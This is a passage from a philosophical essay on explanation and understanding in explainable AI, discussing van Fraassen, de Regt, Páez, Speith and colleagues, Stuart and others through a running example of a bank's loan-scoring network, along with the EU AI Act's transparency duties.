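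The requirement that a speaker believe her answer is correct is hard to meet when she simplifies. An expert may explain the same phenomenon to a child, a student and a colleague. What she tells the child may be too simple to be strictly true, yet the child still seems to understand something. The developer faces a similar problem when she gives loan officers a decision tree with three questions. She could avoid it by making a weaker claim, such as that the network usually refuses people who fail these three tests, which can be true even though the tree is sometimes wrong.

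*Peter Achinstein and the Pragmatic Character of Explanation* disputes the claim in *The Nature of Explanation* that every explanation is pragmatic, or dependent on an audience. It argues that Achinstein's analysis does not undermine Hempel's distinction between pragmatic explanations and others. The bank's case suggests a reason to keep the distinction, since the officer's explanation can fail for the applicant even if it is true that his debts lowered his score.

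### Can anything explain anything?

Van Fraassen hoped that context would solve an old problem about explanation. The height of a tower and the position of the sun explain the length of the tower's shadow. The same trigonometry lets someone calculate the height from the shadow, but the shadow does not seem to explain the height.

Van Fraassen replied with a story in which the shadow does explain the tower's height. A French nobleman says that he built his tower 175 feet high because Marie Antoinette would have been 175 that year, and that its height explains why the shadow reaches his terrace. A maid later tells the guest that the nobleman had killed a woman he loved and had vowed that every evening the shadow would cover the terrace where he first declared his love, so the tower had to be tall enough for that. Van Fraassen thinks the shadow explains the height in the maid's account. One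 could object that the nobleman's vow explains the height, and the shadow is only what he wanted.

Kitcher and Salmon (1987), in *Van Fraassen on Explanation*, raised a more general difficulty. Salmon, in *The Fourth Decade (1978-87)*, recalls that he had studied the theory for years before he noticed it in a discussion with Philip Kitcher. Van Fraassen's formal definition places no restriction on $R$. In logic, a relation is just a set of pairs, so anyone can take an arbitrary truth $A$ and define a relation with a single member:

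$$R = \{\langle A, \langle P, X \rangle\rangle\}$$

$A$ is now relevant to the question by definition. If $P$ is the refusal of the loan and $A$ is the fact that the bank's front door is green, it follows that the bank refused the applicant because its door is green.

Their other example is the question of why John F. Kennedy died on 22 November 1963. The contrast class contains the other days of that year and the possibility that he survived the year. The relevance relation is the influence of the stars, and the answer is a true description of the sky at his birth, from which an astrologer with a suitable theory could derive the date. The answer would then do very well on van Fraassen's tests, because astronomical records make it practically certain and, according to the theory, it strongly favours the right date and no other answer does better.

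Lloyd and Anderson (1993) reply in *Empiricism, Objectivity, and Explanation* that this misreads van Fraassen, a point they credit to Alan Richardson. Van Fraassen wrote that "no factor is explanatorily relevant unless it is scientifically relevant". Context only determines which of the factors already relevant according to accepted science are explanatorily relevant. He would therefore reject the astrological question before assessing any answers to it.

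This is a good defence of what van Fraassen believed, but Salmon knew about that remark and others like it, and thought they had hidden the problem, since the formal definition does not contain the restriction. Kitcher and Salmon also argue that adding the restriction would create a difficulty for van Fraassen. He holds that a good scientific theory only has to fit what people can observe, and that explanatory power beyond this reflects human interests. If some relevance relations are objectively better than others, theories seem to have an objective virtue beyond fitting observations.

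Lloyd and Anderson answer that people can find out which relations are objective only by consulting their best theories. They accept that someone with no scientific grounds for ruling out astrology should not reject the question about Kennedy. This is a reasonable account of how people should respond to questions, but a realist will still say the astrologer's answer was false all along.

Páez thinks that earlier pragmatic theories of explanation lack objectivity, although his own account is pragmatic too. A pragmatist can answer this complaint more firmly when the question is about a trained network than when it is about the world, because the developer can query the network to test which facts about an applicant are relevant. She can then restrict $R$ to facts that affect the network's verdict, alone or in combination with others. This excludes the colour of the door, which is not an input.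 It also excludes the claim that the applicant's low income caused the refusal, if raising his income would never have changed the verdict.

Several facts will usually pass the test, and the audience's question determines which of them to mention. Similarly, Zhu, Lu and Ding (2026) hold in *Understanding-First AI Engineering* that how much someone needs to understand depends on the recipient, the object and the purpose, but that what is true does not depend on the recipient's preferences. A simplification must also preserve the relationships that matter for its intended use.

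### One complete explanation with many extracts

If relevance is objective, perhaps there is a single complete explanation of the refusal, and each person gets part of it. Durán used a similar idea against Páez when he argued that audiences affect how people give explanations but not what explanations are. Salmon found a version of it in Peter Railton's work, which described an ideal explanatory text for each event. For Salmon, this text contains every objectively relevant consideration, and pragmatic factors determine which parts people want to hear.

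Van Fraassen denies that a complete record would be an explanation. He argues that an omniscient being without particular interests would never ask a why-question, so it would have no explanations despite having all the information. He adds that Hanson's answers about the accident cannot be combined, because the planner varies the shrubbery, which the carriage-builder holds fixed. But one record can include both answers, since it can be true both that better brakes would have prevented the accident despite the shrubbery and that a clear view would have prevented it despite the faulty brakes.

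Whether the complete record counts as an "explanation" matters little to the bank. Lloyd and Anderson argue that Railton's and van Fraassen's approaches give the same results about which requests to accept, which explanations to give and how to judge them. Under either approach, someone has to know what the applicant is asking in order to select a few facts for him from an enormous number.

### Matching questions to stakeholders

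Working out what people are asking can be harder than van Fraassen's examples suggest. Salmon points out that some why-questions do not seek explanations. A grieving person who asks why someone died may want sympathy. A rejected candidate who asks why a medical school admitted someone with lower marks may want a moral justification. The applicant whom the bank refused may also want a moral justification, and a correct list of influential inputs would not tell him whether the bank was right to use them.

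Some requests for explanation ask how something was possible. Salmon's example is an airliner that crashed on take-off in Denver and ended up on its back. Turbulence from another aircraft could have flipped it, or ice on one wing. Either answer satisfactorily explained how the crash could have happened, though investigators had not yet established why it did. A developer who finds that her network approved a bankrupt applicant might start with the same kind of question. She could list possible causes, such as large savings or a wrongly entered figure, and then test each one.

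XAI researchers have adopted the general idea that what counts as an explanation depends on the audience and the question. Because researchers use "explainability" for different things, which causes confusion, Nyrup and Robinson (2022), in *Explanatory pragmatism*, propose a single definition that is relative to a context, an audience and a purpose. Two researchers can then agree on what explainability is and still disagree about whether a particular system has it, because they have different purposes in mind. Nyrup and Robinson think their framework makes such disagreements visible, including disagreements about which purposes people ought to pursue.

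They apply the framework to a machine-learning model that predicts whether patients with disorders of consciousness are likely to regain it. The people around such a patient could need different things. A neurologist might want to know whether the prediction relies on signs she considers meaningful, or on something accidental such as which scanner the hospital used. The family, who may have to decide whether treatment should continue, would need to know how often the model is wrong about patients like this one, and in which direction. A list of the brain regions that most affected the prediction could help the neurologist but leave the family no better informed.

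In *Solving the Black Box Problem* (2021), the philosopher Carlos Zednik uses David Marr's levels of analysis to match stakeholders to questions. Questions about what a system does and why that suits the task belong to the computational level. Questions about how the system does it belong to the algorithmic level, and questions about where in the system it happens belong to the implementational level. People who use a model or are subject to its decisions mostly need answers to computational questions. The people who build it also need to know how and where, because they may have to repair it.

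Knowing the audience and its question helps people choose a method of explanation. A surrogate decision tree describes what a network does, so it may suit a loan officer, while a developer fixing a fault may need to examine groups of neurons. But a person's role does not fully determine the question. One refused loan applicant may want to know what to change, and another may suspect discrimination. A regulator usually asks what a model does, but might need to look inside it if she thought it had been built to behave differently during inspections.

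Lists of stakeholders have the same limitation. *Explainability in Context* (Bello, Bello and colleagues, 2025) collects five groups from the literature: developers and researchers, owners, regulators, domain experts such as doctors and bankers, and end-users together with society at large. The last group includes patients, bank customers and anyone else affected. The paper also lists kinds of question that people ask about a model's output, and these are often a better guide to what an explanation needs to contain. For example, someone may ask for the smallest change to an input that would alter the output, or for the largest change that would leave it the same. The refused applicant would usually ask the first question, but an approved applicant who is about to take on a car loan would be better served by the second.

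### Whose questions count

Stakeholders can want incompatible things from the same explanation. The applicant wants to know exactly what would bring his score above 0.5. The bank may worry that applicants who know this will hide their debts for a month, which would make the network less accurate for everybody. A regulator might want the bank to publish how it treats different groups, while the bank wants to keep its methods secret from competitors.

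None of the theories above can settle these conflicts, because each party's question has a good answer. Van Fraassen's theory takes the question as given. Nyrup and Robinson's framework can show that two people disagree about the purpose of an explanation, but someone still has to decide whose purpose takes priority. If nobody decides this openly, the decision will tend to fall to the device's developers, who already have a habit of building devices for people like themselves.

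How much to tell each person depends partly on what they stand to lose and whether they have any alternative. The developer can run the network again, but the applicant sees only what the bank shows him. This is a reason to give him enough information to contest the refusal, even at some cost to the bank. It does not justify giving him every detail, because other borrowers pay for the defaults if the network becomes easy to deceive.

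Zhu and colleagues argue that people who have to answer for decisions need understanding suited to that responsibility, together with evidence, authority and opportunities to respond. They cite Madeleine Elish's idea of a moral crumple zone, in which a person takes the blame for a system they had little control over. A loan officer is in this position if she must sign every refusal but cannot question or overrule a score. A better explanation would not help her much unless the bank also gave her the power to act on it.

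### What the EU's AI Act requires

The European Union's AI Act settles part of the matter for high-risk systems. These include systems that assess people's creditworthiness, except those used to detect financial fraud. The Act distinguishes providers, who develop a system, from deployers, who use it, and the bank in the example is both.

Article 13 requires providers to make a high-risk system transparent enough for deployers to interpret its output and use it appropriately. The instructions must cover the system's intended purpose, its accuracy and the circumstances in which it may create risks. Where applicable, they must also describe what the system can provide to help explain its output.

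Article 14 requires that the people who oversee the system be able to understand its capacities and limitations, interpret its output correctly, disregard or override that output, and stop the system. They must also be able to remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output. These requirements apply as far as is appropriate and proportionate.

Article 86 gives people the right to ask a deployer for "clear and meaningful explanations" of an AI system's role in a decision-making procedure and of the main elements of the decision. The right covers decisions that the deployer bases on the output of most kinds of high-risk system. The decision must have legal or similarly significant effects on the person asking, and that person must consider that it harms their health, safety or fundamental rights.

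The Act therefore treats different audiences differently, much as a pragmatic account recommends. But Article 86 does not specify a contrast class. The bank could tell the applicant that the network produced a score, that a loan officer confirmed the refusal, and that his debts and missed payments were the main reasons. He might still not know whether paying off 4,000 euros would be enough to get the loan. The courts would have to decide whether such a reply counts as meaningful.

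Most of these duties are not yet in force. An amendment postponed the requirements for high-risk systems, as The National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026). They will now apply from 2 December 2027 for uses such as credit scoring, and from 2 August 2028 for AI in products that have their own EU safety rules.

### Explanations that adapt to their audience

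A bank could write separate explanations for its customers, staff and regulators by hand, but it could not anticipate every question. Recent designs use language models to produce explanations for particular audiences. Bello and colleagues propose a three-level framework. At the first level, existing XAI methods and domain knowledge produce an explanation of a single prediction, and the designers try to ensure that it matches the model. At the second, users interact with this explanation and help refine it. At the third, a language model turns the result into ordinary prose for non-experts.

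Errors can enter this arrangement between the first level and the last. A SHAP result might correctly give −0.15 for debts and −0.09 for missed payments, and the language model might then write that the applicant "must reduce his debts to be approved". That does not follow from the numbers, because his score might also pass 0.5 if his missed payments became old enough to stop counting. The designers would need to check fidelity again after the language model writes the explanation, for instance by running the network on the changes the text recommends.

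Liu, Li and Briskin (2026), in *Contextualized Dynamic Explanations*, want the explanation to change during the conversation. Their design is meant for explaining findings from data more than the workings of AI models, but much of it would apply to both. In one scenario, a security system detects that an attacker could reach confidential files through a supplier's old account. The company's lawyers want to know whether this breaks data protection law and whether anyone has already got in. The IT staff want to see the possible routes of attack and try out ways to block them. A software agent keeps a model of each audience's knowledge and goals, updates it as people ask questions, and chooses whether to simplify, elaborate or provide evidence.

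In van Fraassen's terms, such an agent tries to infer $X$ and $R$ from the conversation, and it would often have to guess. Liu and colleagues warn that the memory features of current language models may not distinguish what users know from what they misunderstand. An agent can ask users, but this may interrupt them. Liu and colleagues present the design as a vision with open research problems and do not report a test of a working system.

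They also assume that the communicator decides in advance what the explanation should achieve. If the audience asks about something tangential to that goal, the agent should treat it as out of scope and steer the conversation back. This may be sensible when a journalist is explaining a medical study. But in a bank, it would let the party that made the decision choose which questions people may ask about it. If the bank defined the goal as helping customers improve their applications, and an applicant asked whether his age had counted against him, the agent could steer him back to his debts.

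A design pattern that Zhu and colleagues call "shared evidence with audience-specific views" offers some protection against this. For the loan network, the shared evidence might include the applicant's score, the network's results on altered versions of his application, and the cases in which the surrogate's output differs from the network's. The applicant's letter, the officer's summary and the regulator's report would all draw on this record. If the letter attributed the decision to his income and the report attributed it to his debts, an auditor could check both against the same results.

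The evidence for the pattern is so far analytical. Zhu and colleagues examine their approach in two hypothetical cases, an energy technology discovered by AI and a set of public investment decisions, and say that these cases do not show it works in practice. They also warn that personalisation can turn into persuasion or surveillance. To fit its letter to the applicant, the bank would have to collect information about what he knows and how he responds, and it could also use this to find the wording most likely to stop him from complaining.

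## Understanding as the ability to use what one has grasped

A bank that tailors its letter to an applicant's question still has to find out whether he understood the answer. It could ask him what would happen to his score if he paid off half his debts. Some philosophers of science hold that understanding is the ability to answer such questions or to act on the answers. Páez builds his later work on two such accounts, one by Henk de Regt and the other by Jaakko Kuorikoski and Petri Ylikoski.

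### Seeing consequences without calculating them

Physicists have had different ideas of what it takes to understand something. Lord Kelvin's test was whether one could make a mechanical model of it, while Erwin Schrödinger wanted theories that people could visualise. In *A Contextual Approach to Scientific Understanding*, De Regt and Dieks (2003) seek a general account that allows for such differences. They treat mechanical models and visualisation as tools that help some scientists, in some periods, to use their theories.

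De Regt's central notion is intelligibility, the value scientists attach to the qualities that make a theory easier for them to use. A review of his 2017 book *Understanding Scientific Understanding* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews quotes his proposed test. A theory is intelligible to scientists in a given context if they can recognise its characteristic consequences in qualitative terms "without performing exact calculations". For example, someone who thinks of a gas as a crowd of moving molecules can see, without working out by how much, that heating it in a sealed container will raise the pressure, because faster molecules hit the walls harder and more often.

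The developer of the bank's network, by contrast, can calculate any score exactly, but until she does so she may not know whether an extra 5,000 euros of income would raise or lower it. A loan officer with a three-question tree can see at once that lower debts would move the applicant to a branch that ends in approval. De Regt offers his test as a sufficient condition for intelligibility and leaves room for others, so failing it does not prove that the network is unintelligible. But the test describes well what people lack when they have all the weights and still cannot follow the model.

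Intelligibility also changes over time. Seventeenth-century physicists generally thought that a theory of motion was intelligible only if bodies acted on one another by contact. In Newton's theory of gravity, the sun pulls on the planets across empty space, and the theory was so successful that eighteenth-century physicists came to regard action at a distance as the model of intelligibility. In a passage that Páez quotes, de Regt declines to call only one of these positions correct, because that would not do justice to the history of science.

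Physicists have meant more by calling a theory intelligible than that they can use it. Christiaan Huygens could follow Newton's mathematics but still found attraction across empty space absurd. Likewise, a loan officer might reason well with a decision tree whose rules she thinks are foolish.

If intelligibility depends partly on the user's skills, a bank can improve it in two ways. The developer can cut a decision tree from sixty questions to three, which usually reduces fidelity, or the bank can train its officers until they find the long tree easy to use. XAI researchers mostly consider the first option.

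### Correct answers to what-if questions

Kuorikoski and Ylikoski hold that understanding something means being able to draw correct what-if inferences about it. Páez quotes their list of what such a person can work out: how things would have turned out under other conditions, what effect a particular change would have, and how to get a different result. An applicant who understood his refusal could say whether he would have passed with half the debts, what will happen to his score if he changes employer, and how to raise it above 0.5.

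On this account, other people can check whether someone understands. Ylikoski calls understanding a behavioural concept because people judge it by performance, not by guessing what is in someone's head. One loan officer may picture the decision tree and another may remember a rule of thumb, but both understand if they give the right answers. In *The Illusion of Depth of Understanding*, Ylikoski argues that understanding is knowledge of how things depend on one another, not a special sort of skill, and that people demonstrate it by making correct inferences.

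### What Páez can take from each account

Philosophers often say that a person who understands something has "grasped" how its parts fit together, without saying what grasping is. Páez uses both accounts to explain it. He holds that a person has grasped the connections if she can use them successfully, for example to repair a system, improve it, profit from it or game it. An applicant who moved his debts to his brother's name for a month to get a loan would be dishonest, but he would have shown that he understood something about the network.

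Páez also says that using a surrogate correctly is evidence of understanding the opaque model, but it is better evidence of understanding the surrogate. A loan officer could follow every branch of the tree without a mistake and still be wrong about the network wherever the two disagree. One of Páez's examples involves no opaque model. Benjamin Letham, Cynthia Rudin and their colleagues produced short lists of if-then rules for estimating a patient's risk of stroke, which predicted about as well as several more complicated models. They built the lists from patient data, so a doctor who uses one is reading the model itself. The example supports Rudin's advice to start with readable models more than it supports surrogates.

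Páez wants to stop talking about explanation in AI, so it is also unclear whether he can adopt de Regt's account as a whole. In de Regt's 2017 book, scientists understand a phenomenon if and only if there is an explanation of it that rests on an intelligible theory, fits the observations and is internally consistent. *On scientific understanding with artificial intelligence* (Krenn, Pollice and colleagues, 2022) leaves explanation out of the criterion and says that people can understand a phenomenon if there is an intelligible theory of it. Páez could accept that version as it stands, but not the version in the book.

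The conflict may be mostly about the word "explanation". De Regt does not think all explanations have the same form. In *Scientific understanding*, de Regt (2015) makes intelligibility, rather than truth, the crucial condition for understanding, so idealised and even fictional models can provide it. A faithful decision tree could then give an explanation in de Regt's sense. Páez rejects the word because he thinks explanations must be true, which de Regt does not require.

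The disagreement with Kuorikoski and Ylikoski is more substantial, because they hold that understanding is factive, so someone who draws false what-if inferences has failed to understand. Páez doubts that such an account can require truth, since nobody can observe what would have happened in most cases that did not occur, and he therefore sides with de Regt. His doubt is reasonable about borrowers, because nobody will ever know whether a refused applicant would have repaid. It is much less reasonable about the network, because the developer can run it on an application with half the debts.

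Kuorikoski and Ylikoski's requirement applies only to the conclusions people draw, and a false model can lead to true conclusions. The tree misdescribes how the network calculates, but an officer who uses it may still be right about every change the applicant asks about. Páez can therefore accept that the inferences must be true and still defend false surrogates.

He has a good reason to accept it. The review of de Regt's book objects that a just-so story, invented to fit the facts, could meet all his conditions. ProPublica's model of COMPAS shows how this could happen in AI. The model was easy to follow, matched the scores reasonably well and did not contradict itself. But if Rudin is right that COMPAS does not use race, anyone who relied on the model would have wrongly concluded that changing only a defendant's recorded race would change his score. On Kuorikoski and Ylikoski's account,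 that person would not have understood the scores. De Regt could reply that a model should also fit the results of such changes. But he treats fit with the evidence as a value that scientists may weigh differently in different cases, so his account gives a less definite answer.

### Six abilities and a rejected job applicant

Using a model can involve many different abilities, and few people need all of them. In *Conceptualizing understanding in explainable artificial intelligence (XAI)*, Speith, Crook and colleagues (2024) propose that XAI researchers ask which abilities people have instead of whether they understand a system in general. They looked for a conception of understanding that several disciplines could share, that suited different situations, that researchers could test, and that connected understanding with goals such as fairness. They drew abilities from theories of understanding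 in philosophy, psychology, education and computer science, and sorted them into six groups.

Recognising is knowing what a piece of information stands for. Assessing is judging accurately whether an output or some other aspect of the system is inadequate. Predicting is anticipating what the system will do. Intervening is changing the system or its inputs to achieve a goal. Explaining is describing the causes of an output, or the parts of the system and how they interact. Designing is specifying all the parts a system needs and how they work together to meet its requirements.

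The main example is a system that ranks job applicants using their résumés and test results. A hiring manager uses the ranking to help decide whom to interview. The system puts an applicant named April in tenth place, and the company rejects her.

| Person | What the person needs to do | Ability |
|---|---|---|
| Hiring manager | See that the output gives April's rank | Recognising |
| Hiring manager | Tell April why the company rejected her | Explaining |
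| Job consultant | Tell April which companies' systems will rank her well | Predicting |
| April | Judge whether the rejection was discriminatory | Assessing |
| April | Change her application so that she gets an interview next time | Intervening |
| Sam, an outside auditor | Check the system's results for different groups, and be confident that the pattern will last | Assessing and predicting |
| Developer | Change how an unfair system processes applications | Intervening |
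| Developer | Build a system whose whole decision process is demonstrably fair | Designing |

The consultant and April need to know different things about the same ranking. The consultant reasons forwards from an application to a rank, and long experience may let her do this without knowing what causes the ranking. April has to reason backwards from the rank she wants to a change that would produce it, so she needs to know which facts in her application matter.

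Speith and colleagues arrange the abilities in a pyramid with recognising at the bottom and designing at the top, but they do not think everyone should try to reach the top. The order is not strict. If the manager knows little about the job, he might be able to explain that April's education lowered her rank but not assess whether it should have. Training a network does not count as designing it, because the training algorithm sets the weights. The bank's developer therefore lacks this ability for the network she built, though she would have it for a short list of rules she wrote herself.

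The scheme is useful because it turns a vague demand into a testable one. If a regulator says that hiring managers must understand the system, the company can ask whether they have to predict its rankings, spot bad ones or explain them to applicants. But the lowest ability hardly counts as understanding, because a manager who can read "10th" and knows nothing else about the system could not answer any what-if questions about it.

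The scheme also does not show which device will produce a given ability. Speith and colleagues suggest that a list of influential features could help April assess her rejection. Suppose the system penalises gaps in employment, which are more common among women. The list would include her employment gap but not her sex, so April might conclude that the system had treated her fairly. That judgement would be inaccurate, so by their definition she would not have gained the ability to assess the rejection. Only a test of what people conclude from such lists could show whether the lists give them this ability.

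The philosopher Maya Krishnan thinks that trying to define understanding is a distraction, and that people should work directly on goals such as fairness. She has a point, since Sam could compare how often the system recommends men and women by counting. Speith and colleagues reply that different goals often call for the same abilities, so it helps to describe those abilities separately. They add that people may need to understand a system to find out whether it meets the technical requirements for a goal. April, for example, could not tell from Sam's figures whether the system had treated her fairly. Some goals also include understanding, such as human oversight, which the company cannot claim to have if the person overseeing its system cannot tell when it goes wrong.

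### Skills instead of abilities

Stuart (2025), in *A New Account of Pragmatic Understanding*, argues that having an ability is not enough for understanding. A person with perfect eyesight can see details that a slightly short-sighted person misses, but does not understand anything more. An expert who can find a tumour in an X-ray does understand something. She had to learn to do it, and she does it deliberately and with control. Stuart follows the philosopher Carlotta Pavese in calling such abilities skills.

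In his account, someone has pragmatic understanding of a system if and only if she has the skills to manipulate it successfully and robustly for her goals, and deserves credit for acquiring them. Her understanding improves as her skills do, for instance when she learns to cope with more varied circumstances. She understands the range of things the system lets her do. A pianist understands what one can do with a piano, and a biologist who works with fruit flies understands what one can do with them.

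Stuart disagrees with John Bengson's view that practical understanding is an intellectual grasp of a method. A four-year study of ecologists found that they often developed their skills before anyone had made the method explicit. Similarly, a loan officer at the bank who has used the tree for a year might notice that it tends to be wrong about self-employed people, and check those applications against the network before anyone has written a rule telling her to. An officer who copies every output of the tree can also operate it, but she has much less of the skill Stuart describes.

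The condition about credit is harder to defend. Suppose one officer learns to use the tree in ten minutes and another needs a month. If they end up equally good at it, the second may deserve more praise, but it would be strange to say she understands the tree better. Stuart discusses a similar case, in which an adult learns the meaning of a new traffic sign with hardly any effort. He allows that this may be a deviant kind of pragmatic understanding that earns no praise. But that separates credit from understanding, and leaves learning, purpose and control as the parts of his account that determine whether someone understands.

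Most of the abilities that Speith and colleagues list take some learning, and people use them on purpose. The two accounts will therefore seldom differ about people, though they can differ about machines and about what scientists gain from using them.

### Science done with AI

Krenn and colleagues asked dozens of scientists how computers had helped them to understand something new. In one case, researchers used a computer to search for the structure of ammonia under high pressure. They expected densely packed ammonia molecules, but the search found alternating layers of NH₂ and NH₄. The understanding came from the researchers, who recognised this as spontaneous ionisation, a process familiar from the chemistry of acids and bases. The idea became a general principle that chemists can apply to matter under high pressure without running a simulation.

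AlphaFold, which predicts the three-dimensional structure of proteins, is a harder case. Krenn and colleagues compare it to an oracle. They accept that its predictions will transform biochemistry, but deny that the predictions directly provide understanding in de Regt's sense, because nobody can yet apply the principles behind them elsewhere. Stuart says that any laboratory that uses AlphaFold has some pragmatic understanding of protein folding, because the system's abilities combine with the scientists' skills and their responsibility for the results.

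Stuart is too generous here if a laboratory only submits sequences and reads off structures. Its members would have learned to use AlphaFold, but without it they could not say how a protein would fold, and they could not tell when one of its answers was implausible. He is closer to the truth when he treats AI as a tool. Scientists who learn to use a tool first understand what it allows them to do, and only through that what they study with it. How much they learn about proteins depends on what they do with the structures. A biologist who predicts the effect of a mutation, tests her prediction and changes her mind is building skills that concern proteins as well as software.

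AI might also be a collaborator in a limited sense. Stuart cites a proposal by Donal Khosrowi and colleagues to divide credit according to factors such as a contribution's relevance and originality, and the effort, control and leadership that went into it. An AI system could score well on relevance and poorly on effort and leadership. Stuart thinks such a system can contribute to a group's understanding in this way without understanding anything itself.

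### Whether AI systems can pass the test

If understanding is an ability, it seems to follow that a machine with that ability understands. Kristian Barman and colleagues accept this and propose a benchmark that applies equally to people and AI systems. It measures how far an agent has a sufficiently complete representation of a phenomenon, can explain it adequately, and can draw a broad range of correct what-if inferences about it.

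Stuart rejects the conclusion. He thinks behaviour may reveal little about what an AI system represents, or whether it represents anything, and that producing explanations may be an ability rather than a skill. In his view, skills require intentional action, and an agent is responsible for its skills only if it is aware of the consequences of its actions and can control them. He thinks current and near-future AI systems meet neither condition, because AlphaFold has no idea what a protein is, and an algorithm is a set of rules, which cannot act. Stuart also argues that grasping an explanation or a body of theory usually takes skill, so these systems would lack the other kinds of understanding too.

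He does not defend all of this in detail and says he is following the majority view among philosophers of AI. The remark about rules proves little, because people who ask whether an AI system understands usually mean the running system, not the rules it follows. He also says that nobody can program a skill, but developers do not program what a network learns. His account excludes AI systems on the ground that they do not act intentionally, which his opponents would dispute. He supports keeping some such condition, however, by pointing out that calculators and telescopes have abilities far beyond ours, yet nobody credits them with an intellectual achievement.

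Leyton-Brown and Shoham (2024), in *Understanding Understanding*, take the opposite view and define understanding entirely by performance. They describe a subject as a set of questions $q$, together with the probability of asking each one and a score $S$ between 0 and 1 for each answer. An answer that scores 0 is ridiculous. A person or machine that gives the answers $a(q)$ understands the subject if

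$$\mathbb{E}_q\big[S(q,a(q))\big] \ge PG \qquad \text{and} \qquad \Pr_q\big[S(q,a(q)) = 0\big] \le RID$$

$PG$ is a passing grade, such as 0.7, and $RID$ is the largest acceptable rate of ridiculous answers, such as 0.001. Saying "I don't know" can earn a good score if the question is an unsolved problem, but a very poor one if the question is 1 + 1. The limit on ridiculous answers makes the test demanding, because an examiner who wanted to be 95% confident that the rate was below 1 in 1,000 would have to ask about 3,000 random questions and get no ridiculous answers.

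Leyton-Brown and Shoham judged that the language models of 2024 met this standard only in very narrow subjects, such as the capitals of countries. Models have improved a great deal since then, and anyone can repeat the test using the same definition. The results would not change Stuart's verdict, since he thinks AI systems lack something other than performance.

Krenn and colleagues also allow that a machine could understand, though in 2022 they had found none that had acquired new scientific understanding by itself. They count a machine as understanding a theory if it can recognise the theory's characteristic consequences without exact computation and use them in a new context. The phrase "without exact computation", which comes from De Regt, is awkward here because everything a computer does is computation. Presumably they mean that the machine should not have to solve the theory's full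 equations each time. They also propose a test in which a human or a machine teaches a theory to a student, and a referee questions both. If the referee cannot tell the student's explanations from the teacher's by their quality in a variety of contexts, the teacher counts as understanding the theory.

Freeborn (2026) takes a middle position in *A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems*, requiring reliable predictions but also setting conditions on how the system makes them. The system must have an internal model that captures real regularities in its subject, and there must be a stable way of translating between the model and the subject. Freeborn counts a regularity as real if a short description of it compresses the data and supports predictions much better than chance. He argues that neural networks often meet these conditions, to varying degrees, but that their understanding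 is "fractured" because it tends to consist of many pieces that each work locally, with few general principles to connect them.

The bank's network fits this description. If its neurons use ReLU, it scores applicants like the refused man with one weighted sum and people with large savings with another. It might therefore have some systematic understanding of who repays, as Freeborn defines it, without anything resembling a lender's general ideas about risk. Freeborn does not claim that this is what people ordinarily mean by understanding, or that it is enough for the best scientific understanding. Stuart could accept that the network has such a model and still deny that it has a skill. They disagree more about which achievements should count as understanding than about what networks do.

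### Memorising, guessing and parroting

Tests of ability can give the wrong result for people as well as machines. Krishnan regards abilities as a consequence of interpretability, not as what it consists of. Speith and colleagues consider a similar objection about understanding, that someone may understand a decision but be unable to put it into words. They accept that abilities may not capture the whole concept, but point out that the missing ability often matters, since a hiring manager who understands why April was rejected but cannot explain it is no help to her.

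The more serious worry is that people may give right answers without understanding. A manager could repeat a memorized explanation, and a consultant could guess correctly when the only possible outputs are "interview" and "no interview". Speith and colleagues reply that neither person has the ability they appear to have, because parroting doesn't count as explaining, nor guessing as predicting. This is fair as a matter of definition, but a researcher still has to tell the cases apart. Speith and colleagues suggest asking people to reformulate an explanation or make predictions about a range of altered cases. They also advise against relying on self-reports, because people can feel that they understand when they do not.

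Altered cases make it much harder to succeed by guessing. The bank could show a loan officer pairs of applications that differ in a single fact, one of which the network approves and the other it refuses. It would mix in pairs that get the same verdict, so she couldn't assume the verdicts differ. An officer who always answered "refused" would get one application wrong in every pair with different verdicts. One who tossed a coin for each application would get both right in a quarter of the pairs, and would get ten pairs in a row right about once in a million attempts.

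Memorising is harder to rule out when the device is simple. A tree with three yes-or-no questions distinguishes at most eight kinds of applicant, so an officer could memorise all eight verdicts and then answer every what-if question about the tree. On Ylikoski's view, she understands how its verdicts depend on the answers. She may have no idea why a lender would care about debts, but it is hard to say what else she is missing. Nobody could memorise the network's verdicts, because even if each of its twenty inputs could take only ten values, there would be $10^{20}$ possible applications. Anyone who predicts its verdicts well on unfamiliar applications must have found some pattern in them.

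The same reasoning applies to machines, but they can memorise far more. Freeborn describes a 2017 experiment in which researchers assigned labels to the training data at random, so that there was no pattern to find. Large networks learned the labels perfectly, which they could only have done by memorising them. When the labels were real, networks of the same kind also did well on new cases. A perfect score on the training data therefore shows very little, and a network that could have memorised its data may not have done so.

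For Leyton-Brown and Shoham, how a system produces its answers does not matter, as long as they are good enough across the whole subject. An enormous table that listed a good answer to every question would pass. They think explanations can reduce the number of questions an examiner has to ask, because someone who can explain one answer should be able to answer many similar questions. A student who explains how to carry digits can presumably add numbers the examiner has not tried. But this saves effort only if the student uses the method she describes. If she has only memorized the explanation, the examiner still has to test her on new sums.

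## What naturalism contributes and where its standards come from

Naturalists think philosophers who want to know what understanding is, and how people reach it, should use what the sciences have found out about people. An examiner who wants to catch students who have only memorised an explanation is in a similar position. She needs to know what students tend to memorise and which questions expose it, and she will learn this by observing students, not by defining understanding more carefully.

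### Quine's proposal

The best-known case for naturalism is Quine's *Epistemology Naturalized* (1969). Epistemology is the philosophical study of knowledge and the justification of beliefs. Since Descartes, many epistemologists had hoped to show that science rests on something more certain than itself, usually immediate sensory experience. Quine divides this project into two tasks and argues that both are hopeless.

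One task was to prove truths about nature from truths about experience. David Hume had already given up on this in the eighteenth century. Even a modest generalisation covers more cases than anyone has observed, so nobody can deduce it from observations. Even with records of 10,000 borrowers, the bank cannot deduce that the next borrower like them will repay.

The other task was to translate statements about physical things into statements about experience. Rudolf Carnap came nearest to doing this in a 1928 book. Quine thinks it cannot be done because most statements have observable consequences only in combination with many others. Suppose the bank's developer predicts from her decision tree that the network would approve an applicant if his debts were halved, and the network still refuses him. The failed prediction doesn't show whether the tree is unfaithful to the network, she misread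 the tree, or someone mistyped the debts.

If science cannot be rebuilt from experience, Quine asks, "Why not settle for psychology?" Psychologists can study how people turn a small amount of sensory stimulation into an elaborate theory of the world.

Earlier philosophers would have called this use of psychology circular, since psychology is one of the sciences that epistemology was supposed to justify. Quine replies that the circularity matters only to someone who wants to justify science without relying on it. Someone who wants to understand how evidence leads to theory can use any available information. He borrows Otto Neurath's image of a sailor rebuilding his boat while afloat in it. A psychologist who studies how people reason about an AI model likewise has to rely on her own reasoning. She can still use a well-tested part of that reasoning, such as statistics, to check other parts.

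### Practice and psychology

Páez draws on scientific practice and psychology in calling for a naturalistic account of understanding, and each kind of evidence has limits.

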